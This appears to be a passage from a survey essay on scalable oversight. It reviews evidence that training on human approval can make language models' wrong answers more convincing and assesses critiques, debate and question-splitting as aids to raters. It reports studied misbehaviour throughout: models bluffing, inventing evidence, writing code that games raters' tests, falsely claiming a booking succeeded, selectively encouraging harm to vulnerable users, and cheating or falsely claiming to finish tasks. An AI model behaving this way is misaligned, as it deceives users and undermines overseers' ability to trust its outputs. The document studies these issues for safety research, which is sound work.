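The worked example shows that optimising for approval can make answers worse, but not that it usually does, and only experiments with human raters can show how often their mistakes have this pattern. The argument needs convincing errors to exist, the model to be able to produce them, and the reward model to score them above correct answers. Accuracy no longer collapses at 16 samples if any one of these is missing:

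| Change to the example | Accuracy at $n=4$ | Accuracy at $n=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 63% | 18.5% |
| All wrong answers are plainly wrong | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Only one answer in 10,000 is a convincing error | 94% | 99.8% |
| Raters approve convincing errors 75% of the time | 94% | over 99.9% |

There are almost no convincing errors for a short sum that a program can check. The case for encainide in 1985 was a convincing error. A model could easily have produced it from the medical literature of the time and scored better than with a more cautious answer. On a disputed moral question, people can't even agree which answers are wrong.

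Rare errors can do more harm than the table suggests. If one answer in 10,000 is a convincing error, accuracy still falls to 37% when the model samples 10,000 answers. Reinforcement learning can also make a rare answer common once it has earned a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained on mathematics problems with another AI as the judge. In 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, the model's performance collapsed, mostly because it learned to give an empty answer, which the judge accepted.

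The last row of the table may also be too optimistic about training. Best-of-$n$ sampling chooses between finished answers, but reinforcement learning strengthens habits, and trying to be correct doesn't always produce a correct answer. Suppose a model gets a hard problem right 30% of the time and its other attempts are plainly wrong. Raters would approve 31% of its honest attempts, since $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31$. If it bluffed convincingly every time, they would approve 75%, so training would favour bluffing even though raters prefer a correct answer to a bluff. Training favoured the word "python" for a similar reason. The checker accepted every correct sum, but the model couldn't always produce one. When researchers made a false approval occur only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

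The incentive to bluff should therefore be strongest on the hardest tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures fit the argument, but they don't establish that mistaken approval during training caused the behaviour.

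## Whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing

In theory, a model that can't solve a problem may earn more approval by bluffing than by making an honest attempt. Researchers need tests with people to find out whether ordinary training teaches models to bluff, and few have run them.

An answer is persuasive to the extent that raters approve it, whether or not it is correct. If the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, rises after training, the model's wrong answers have become more convincing. A rise in overall approval isn't a sign of trouble, because a model that gives more correct answers should win more approval.

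Testing whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing requires comparing the model before and after that training, because wrong answers often look right anyway. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited a small Apple model that runs on users' own devices. The researchers trained a classifier to separate the model's confident correct answers from its confident wrong ones, using 15 features that a user could see, such as length and hedging. Given one answer of each kind, the classifier scored the correct one higher about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These features therefore give users little help in spotting confident wrong answers, but the result doesn't show that training on approval is the reason.

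Researchers can also make a model misleading on purpose, by instructing it to deceive people or training it on examples of bad behaviour. This doesn't show whether a developer who only wanted good answers would end up with a misleading model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They call unintended misleading "U-Sophistry" and deliberately induced misleading "I-Sophistry".

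### An experiment with 45 raters

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had two possible answers. The model chose one and argued for it. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a given problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

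The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of arguments for answers to such questions. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two models and choose the better answer.

The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Raters in a pilot study had typically judged a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

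Human raters then judged answers from the model before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had written each answer. For the reading task, 35 native English speakers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

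| | Reading, reward from ratings of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False approval rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False approval rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

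Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reproduces the result for the Chatbot Arena reward, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points there. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't rise merely because the model failed on different questions. After training, raters in the first setting did worse than random guessing.

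The raters seemed to try at least as hard when checking the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and ran slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programming raters made more mistakes after the model was trained, although with so few raters the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The trained model's faulty programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the earlier model's faulty programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. In one example, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. Raters easily found the fault in the earlier model's program because it was in a short, separate function. They couldn't follow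 the trained model's program, so they relied on their tests, all of which it passed. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, some of it was nonsense or supported the other answer, and one argument started in favor of answer A and ended in favor of B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One rater agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

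Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing every official test. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect. *Tall tales at different scales* likewise reports that models learned to lie when their evaluator made systematic mistakes.

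The distinction between unintended and deliberate misleading also matters for detection. Earlier researchers used a model's internal activity to identify bad programs, and their method worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own programming model, and it did little better than guessing.

### Stories the model couldn't read

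Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but dispute that the original experiment shows this happening under ordinary conditions. When they reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so it would be right about half the time regardless of the passage.

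The training code kept only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of those used in training lacked enough information to answer the questions. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it answered 95% of the same questions correctly from the full text.

The reward model had even less information. Its inputs were the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so it could only reward an argument for sounding right. An appendix to the original paper lists only these inputs, but few readers would have grasped the consequences from the list.

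Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

The researchers also tried shortening the passages again while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, and they had defined the problem as that fall. So the shortened passages can't be the whole explanation, although the critique says at one point that the problem came entirely from them and the reward model's missing passage. The new model or the new prompts must also have made a difference. Each run needed eight powerful processors for about three days, and the researchers didn't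 have the computing budget to find out which.

The critique has a larger gap, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human raters. In the original experiment, accuracy hardly changed, and the main change was a rise in false approvals. A model whose arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at 50% would pass the critics' test. The repaired model also still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody asked people whether those answers had become more convincing. Its higher accuracy doesn't rule this out, because in the earlier best-of-$n$ example accuracy also rose at first, while a growing share of the remaining wrong answers were convincing.

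### What survives of each result

The original researchers replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that they had meant the reward models to be flawed, to imitate raters who can't check a long article in the time available. They hadn't instructed the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving them. They also said that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to train on long texts.

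The reply is fair about intention, since nothing suggests that Wen and colleagues wanted the model to mislead raters, but it is less convincing about realism. A rater with three minutes can still look up a quotation, as the raters in their study could, while a reward model that never sees the passage can't check an answer against it. Some companies may shorten their training texts, but a developer who noticed that the model couldn't answer most of its questions would presumably fix the problem.

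The reading result supports a weaker conclusion than Wen and colleagues claimed. Real people did accept more wrong answers after the model was trained, but the model usually lacked what it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have recognised the right answer. The result doesn't establish that the same thing happens when a model has what it needs.

The programming result holds up better. The code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues, who didn't rerun the training, raised this possibility but said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. The models trained on true correctness presumably faced the same limits, yet they misled raters much less, which also suggests that the limits weren't the main cause.

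The reward in the programming experiment came from two easy tests chosen to imitate raters, not from human ratings. The programs were very short, the ten raters were students, and the model had 7 billion parameters and is now very old. Despite these weaknesses, the experiment is decent evidence that optimising for what raters check leaves errors they don't check, but it gives no basis for estimating how large the effect would be for a current model writing a program the size of Bun.

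### Ratings from users and from paid raters

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with what someone already thinks. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it can make a wrong answer convincing even if the model has no skill at argument. Sharma and colleagues published the best-known early study in 2023. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that raters in Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. Optimising for a model of those preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. The models they studied are long obsolete, but raters may still prefer answers that agree with the user.

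In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. The withdrawal shows that a developer can release such a model by mistake, but it doesn't alone show which part of the training was to blame. Chandna and colleagues say, without naming a model, that training on users' feedback has caused released systems to mislead people. They consider this importantly different from training on paid raters' feedback, which Wen and colleagues' experiment was meant to study.

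Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, following instructions, and the developer can check their work. Users judge answers to their own questions, often by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They may know things a paid rater doesn't, such as whether the advice worked. But they may also want to hear a particular answer, and they often click before finding out whether the answer they got was right.

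The difference isn't always clear in practice. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models learned from users, because it was trained on ratings from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public judge answers to their own questions.

Developers have an obvious reason to train on users' ratings, which cost them nothing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what might happen if they did. (Carroll is also one of the authors of the critique.) They trained a version of Llama 3 that had already been through safety training, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. There were four kinds of conversation:

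| Conversation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Talking about a harmful urge | Encouragement | To encourage it |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
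| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The booking conversations are a version of Lang and colleagues' example of hidden error messages, since the user can't see that the tool failed. A real user would find out later that there was no ticket, but by then the thumbs-up would already be in the training data.

Williams and colleagues also tried a version of the conversations about harmful urges in which only vulnerable users rewarded encouragement. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who read 50 of these conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, since $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the trained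 models no worse than before.

Another language model played the users and was told what to reward, so the experiment can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. It does show that a model can learn to treat a small group differently if that group rewards it. This would barely change the average false approval rate. If raters accepted every wrong answer given to this 2% of users and no others, the overall rate would be only about 2%, assuming the model was wrong equally often with everyone.

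### How persuasive models can be when asked

Training on approval is more worrying if models can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Compared with an unrelated chat, ordinary people shifted participants' agreement by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and the AI by about 12.9.

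The researchers instructed the models to persuade by providing information. The study therefore shows how persuasive models can be and suggests how they persuade, but it doesn't show that training on approval makes them persuasive.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so someone trying to check 37 claims would have had about 23 seconds for each.

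Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Ratings from people like this would do little to train a reward model to penalise false claims, although paid raters told to check facts might do better. Developers could perhaps help them by limiting the length of answers.

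Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading limits how much one conversation can change public opinion, but it matters less for training, because raters judge answers straight away.

### Experimental medicine and philosophy

None of these experiments trained a model on ratings of medical or philosophical answers and then measured whether its wrong answers had become more convincing. The nearest evidence concerns sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites one study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, and another in which they validated either side of a moral conflict depending on whose perspective they were given. However, agreeing with a user's mistake is different from persuading a sceptical physician that a wrong answer is right.

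For experimental treatments, the original reading task may be more informative than the repaired one. In the original, a fault in the code meant that the model usually lacked the information it needed and the reward model couldn't check the answer. This is the normal situation with an untested drug, and no repair can supply the result of a trial that hasn't happened. The comparison is imperfect because the reading model had to choose one of two answers, while a model asked about a new drug can say that nobody knows, and a physician can reward it for that.

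Researchers could test this directly by asking physicians to rate a model's claims about ongoing trials, training the model on those ratings, and asking the physicians to rate its new claims. Once the trial results were out, the researchers could count how many wrong claims the physicians had approved before and after training. This would take years unless the researchers used completed trials whose results neither the physicians nor the model had seen.

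Counting false approvals on a moral question requires deciding which answer is wrong, but researchers could detect a rise in them without doing so if the question has one correct answer. Suppose that, before training, 45% of raters accept a model's case that the pig experiments are acceptable, and 40% of another group accept its case that they are not. After training, the figures are 65% and 60%. One of the two conclusions must be wrong, and approval of it has risen by 20 points whichever it is. The test fails if correctness depends on a person's standpoint, because both conclusions could then be right.

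## Helping raters with critiques, debate and smaller questions

If raters approve wrong answers because they miss the flaws, a developer can give them help, most readily from another AI model. One model can write a critique of an answer's flaws, or two models can argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. A model or a person can also split a question that is too large to judge into smaller ones, whose answers people then check. These methods are forms of scalable oversight, which some researchers call amplified oversight.

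Critiques, debate and smaller questions all rely on the assumption that people can judge an answer more easily with this help than without it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) gives the example that confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding one. The line-break bug in Django's username check illustrates this well.

### Testing the help on people who need it

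To find out whether help works, researchers need a task that the helped people can't judge alone but somebody else can. Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to do this in 2021, which is now called sandwiching. As Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe it, the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. For example, it might know more medicine than the general public but less than doctors. The test then has three steps:

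1. Members of the public judge medical answers alone.
2. Members of the public judge the answers with the model's help, but without asking a doctor.
3. The researchers score both sets of verdicts against the doctors' verdicts.

If the group that gets help does nearly as well as the doctors, the method has made up for the missing expertise. Researchers hope it would then also help doctors supervise a model that knows more than they do.

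Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, using known correct answers instead of experts. People who could chat with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone, and also better than they did without it, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes.

Sandwiching can only be as reliable as the experts whose judgment it treats as correct. If a test in 1985 had used cardiologists as the experts, a method that brought the public up to their level would have led people to approve of encainide. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing on completed research whose results the model hasn't seen, which would work for clinical trials that have since reported. On a disputed moral question, researchers would first have to decide who the experts are.

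### Critiques

Saunders and colleagues trained a model to criticise summaries of stories and articles. They asked people to find as many flaws as they could in each summary, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt or edit them. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote others to be misleading, each with a flaw that was hard to spot.

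| | Alone | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found any flaw in a model's summary | 54% | 78% |
| Found the planted flaw in a misleading summary | 27% | 45% |
| Reported flaws that the misleading summary's author accepted as valid | 73% | 71% |

Judging by the last row, people don't seem to have simply accepted every complaint, which is a risk when they are shown a list of them. But the assisted group still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found that models could sometimes identify a poor answer without producing a critique that explained why it was poor. This gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models.

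OpenAI later applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, with the same kind of human feedback that developers use for chatbots. CriticGPT was meant to help people who can't judge code well, so the researchers needed a way for people to judge its critiques. They had contractors insert subtle bugs into a model's programs and write down what they had done. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each program. Because they knew about at least one real bug, they could see which critiques had found it.

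Contractors, who typically had five years of Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each program, caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT. For bugs that occurred naturally in a model's code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its critiques instead of starting from scratch caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

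The critic was also useful outside programming. The researchers ran it on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless", mostly unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, second raters marked only 6% of "flawless" answers that low. The comparison is loose because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, and some raters may have agreed with a critique that was wrong.

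The programs in these tests were short, and none spanned several files. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study bugs spread across many lines. The memory error in the port of Bun to Rust was such a bug.

### False alarms

OpenAI now uses a review model on all the pull requests in its internal repositories. Trębacz, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, says the model can list every issue it suspects, which catches more bugs but raises more false alarms, or only those it is fairly sure of. She suggests that a comment is worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the comment is right, $B$ the time it saves if so, $V$ the time it takes to check, and $F$ the time lost if it is wrong and someone acts on it. In symbols, the condition is roughly

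$$pB > V + (1-p)F$$

With $B = 10$ hours, $V = 1$ hour and $F = 2$ hours, a comment is worthwhile if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. If checking takes four hours instead of one, the threshold rises to 50%.

Checking a comment can take a long time. Trębacz several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found only after an hour's work that it was right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments also struggled, because they didn't maintain the code. So the assumption that a reported bug is easy to confirm holds for the username check but not for every bug. According to the summary of Trębacz's talk, 80% of developers' reactions to the comments were positive, but this is another approval rate and doesn't show how many comments were correct.

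A reviewer that complains too much can look thorough. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short functions, half of them correct and half with a bug, and asked whether each function met its description. The models couldn't run any tests. The researchers asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a fix. On a standard set of programming problems called HumanEval, three of the models wrongly rejected this share of the correct functions:

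| Model | Verdict alone | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |

The longer instructions did make these models less likely to accept buggy code. Claude's rate fell from 2.4% to 0.6%. But most of the code a reviewer sees may be correct. If 90 of 100 functions were correct, Claude with the longest instructions would reject about 32 of those 90 and nearly all of the ten bad ones, so fewer than a quarter of its rejections would be right. Across all five models and three sets of problems, almost half of the wrong rejections cited a logic error that wasn't there, and another 14% relied on a requirement the model had made up.

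These are older models, and they saw only a function and its description. Trębacz reports that further training and access to the whole codebase made OpenAI's reviewer much more precise. Jin and Chen propose running tests on both the original code and the model's suggested fix, so a person doesn't have to settle every complaint.

False alarms also matter if developers train a model on verdicts from raters who used critiques. In the earlier best-of-$n$ example, a critic that lowered approval of convincing errors from 85% to 75% would solve the problem, because raters approved 80% of correct answers. But if its false alarms also lowered approval of correct answers to 70%, the reward model would still score the errors higher. A developer therefore needs to know how critiques affect ratings of good answers as well as bad ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on such ratings, which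 would have been expensive, and they note that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

### Debate

A rater who can't tell whether a critique is right could ask for a critique of the critique. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei developed this idea into a debate between two AI models. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a debater would do best by telling the truth.

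Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the debate went as follows:

1. Two copies of a model read the whole story, and each received one of the answers to defend. The judge couldn't see the story.
2. Both wrote an argument of up to 150 words at the same time. They could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that really appeared in it.
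3. Each read the other's argument and replied, for three rounds in all.
4. The judge chose an answer.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

| Help | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by sampling several arguments and picking the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. With a single adviser, this lowered the model judges' accuracy, much as optimising for approval did in the earlier examples. In debates it raised their accuracy, because the debater with the right answer benefited more from the added persuasiveness than the one with the wrong answer. This is probably the best evidence for debate, since it suggests that persuasiveness can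 help the judge when models compete.

Verified quotations partly make up for the judges' main handicap, which was that they couldn't see the story. A rater facing a million lines of code can see all of it but can't understand it all. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate on nine tasks, including some in mathematics, programming and logic where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. Debate beat a single adviser on every task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. All the judges were models, and the researchers suspect that models have had little practice at judging debates, so people might do better.

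In another version of the experiment, the adviser chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. The judge was then as easily convinced when the adviser chose a wrong answer as when it chose a right one. When an opponent could reply, the judge was much better at resisting wrong answers but also rejected a few more right ones.

### Debates about medical claims

Raters often have opinions about medicine before a debate begins, whereas most people had none about the science-fiction stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. Each judge gave an initial verdict, either followed a three-round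 debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioned a single copy, and then answered again. As in the earlier experiments, the single copy had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong side. The researchers took the correct answers from an existing dataset in which experts had checked the claims against journal articles.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
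| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over a single adviser was clear among the mainstream judges, but among the sceptics it was small enough that it could be due to chance ($p = 0.2$).

Kenton and colleagues point out about their own results that an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges were about 84% accurate when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, one right about 70% of the time would have matched the debate, and a better one would have beaten it. The stronger argument for debate is that a supervisor often doesn't know how reliable the adviser is. When the adviser was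 wrong, it persuaded about half of the judges who had started with the right answer to abandon it.

The judges also remained too confident. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to an adviser. A judge who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25.

Each of these claims had an answer in the published literature, and the debaters had relevant sources to cite. If one debater misread a study, the other could quote the passage that showed the mistake. In a 1985 debate about encainide, by contrast, neither side could have cited the trial deaths, because the trial hadn't taken place yet. One side could have pointed out that there was no adequate trial, which would have shown the judge that nobody knew the answer. But the judge would also have needed the option to say "not known", which most debate experiments don't offer.

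### Splitting a question into parts

Christiano and colleagues proposed a scheme in 2018 in which a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model can help with the parts of still harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

Google DeepMind used a simpler kind of splitting to check facts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, collected 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model and had careful human raters establish which were accurate. They then trained an AI rater to divide a sentence into separate factual claims, search the web for evidence on each, select quotations, and judge the claims and then the whole sentence. The AI rater did this 50 times per sentence, took the most common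 verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as its confidence.

Overall, the AI rater was more accurate than people, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of several people. The researchers therefore used people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all sentences |
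|---|---|
| People, by majority | 80.6% |
| The AI rater | 87.7% |
| The AI rater, with people deciding the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same risk, that raters might always defer to an answer that comes with a persuasive explanation. Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Two opposing sets of arguments, similar to a one-round debate, didn't help. That is less encouraging than Rahman and colleagues' result, though their judges had three rounds and could ask questions.

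The benefit also faded in a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence then made no significant difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

### Parts that still need judgement

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that splitting will be enough for the hardest tasks. They argue that some of the parts will need the same kind of judgement as the whole, whereas most proposals assume that a person can judge every part correctly. The claim that encainide would help heart-attack survivors live longer could have been split like this:

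| Part | Could a cardiologist have checked it in 1985? |
|---|---|
| Does encainide suppress extra heartbeats? | Yes, from published studies |
| Do patients with more extra beats have a higher risk of sudden death? | Yes, from patient records |
| Does suppressing the beats prevent deaths? | No |

Splitting the claim helps by isolating the part nobody had tested. But a cardiologist who had to estimate the answer to that part would have relied on the same theory as before, and would probably have been just as wrong.

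Most parts of a program are easier to judge than the whole, but a fault may lie in how the parts interact. In Bun's memory error, for example, the new code and the library could each look fine alone. Judging many parts also gives a rater more chances to make a mistake. If someone judged each of Bun's 1,448 Zig files with 99.9% accuracy and their mistakes were independent, they would have only a 23% chance of getting every file right.

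Bowkis and colleagues also object that the parts can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten studies each support the conclusion that a model is safe, each has a 10% chance of being mistaken, and one sound study would be enough. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%. A person could check every study carefully and still be far too confident about the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that are related like this. They expect the problem to be worse when AI systems do the research, because copies of a model have the same training.

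Code review already involves this risk. Trębacz notes that the same model writes and reviews code at OpenAI, so it may learn to write code that the reviewer doesn't flag. She also sees developers starting to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code is safe to release.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider how often this is true an open question. The obvious response to shared mistakes is to combine raters who make different ones. Jain and colleagues' results give this approach some support, since people did better than the AI on exactly the sentences where the AI had low confidence.

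That response works only for mistakes the AI is unsure about. The reported figures imply that the AI rater was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it decided alone. Those mistakes, which no person reviewed, make up roughly three quarters of the errors left in the best version of the system. A developer could also have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts to estimate how common such errors are. People would still miss errors they share with the AI, such as trusting the guidelines that recommended elastic stockings for stroke patients.

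### Disputed moral questions

All three methods can improve an answer about the pig experiments. A critic could notice that the answer exaggerates how many lives the research would save, or that it ignores an awkward implication of the principle it relies on. Two debaters could give the judge the best case for each side. Splitting the question into smaller ones separates the factual parts from whether the research justifies the pigs' suffering.

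But the last of these parts is the original dispute, and it is no easier to judge on its own. Even after a perfect debate, the result could depend on whether the judge was a utilitarian or a defender of animal rights. Rahman and colleagues had an answer key, so they could tell which judges in their experiment had moved towards the truth. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a judge who changes their mind about the pigs has seen a mistake in their earlier view or has just been persuaded by a better debater.

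The case for debate also depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. Khan and colleagues could confirm this for their stories because they knew the right answers. Nobody can confirm it this way for a moral question, and if the correct answer depends on one's standpoint, two debaters who contradict each other could both be arguing honestly.

Researchers could still measure whether help makes people reason better. Carlsmith's proposed experiment would do this with planted mistakes, much as Saunders and McAleese did with summaries and code. Researchers could also run each debate twice, reversing the order of the speakers the second time. Khan and colleagues did this with their model judges because the order affected the verdicts. Order also affected professional philosophers' judgments in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments. If debate made people's verdicts depend less on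 order, that would be an improvement, whichever side they chose.

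## Training on checkable tasks and relying on transfer to the rest

Critiques, debate and splitting questions into smaller ones are all ways to get better ratings of hard answers. A developer could instead train a model only on tasks whose answers people or programs can check, and hope for transfer, meaning that the model also does well on tasks nobody could supervise. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the view that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will produce such transfer.

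Bowkis and colleagues think ordinary feedback on similar tasks explains models' skill at writing better than transfer from checkable tasks does. No program can check an essay, but people are fairly good judges of writing and can give that feedback.

### Skill and the aim to be correct

For the plan to work, both a model's skill at finding correct answers and its aim to be correct have to carry over to the unsupervised tasks. Aiming to be correct here means giving the answer the model's knowledge best supports, even if a different answer would score higher. Burns and colleagues draw a related distinction between honesty, which is reporting what the model believes to be true, and truthfulness, which is reporting what is true.

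Checkable tasks can teach a model skill, but they provide much less evidence about what the model is aiming for. Suppose one model answers a sum with the result it calculates, and another with the result it predicts the checker will accept. If the checker is perfect, their answers are identical, so training rewards them equally. Their answers would differ only on a question the checker could get wrong, such as whether encainide saved lives, asked in 1985. The first model would give its best estimate, while the second would say yes because cardiologists would have approved of that answer.

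### Learning from a weaker supervisor

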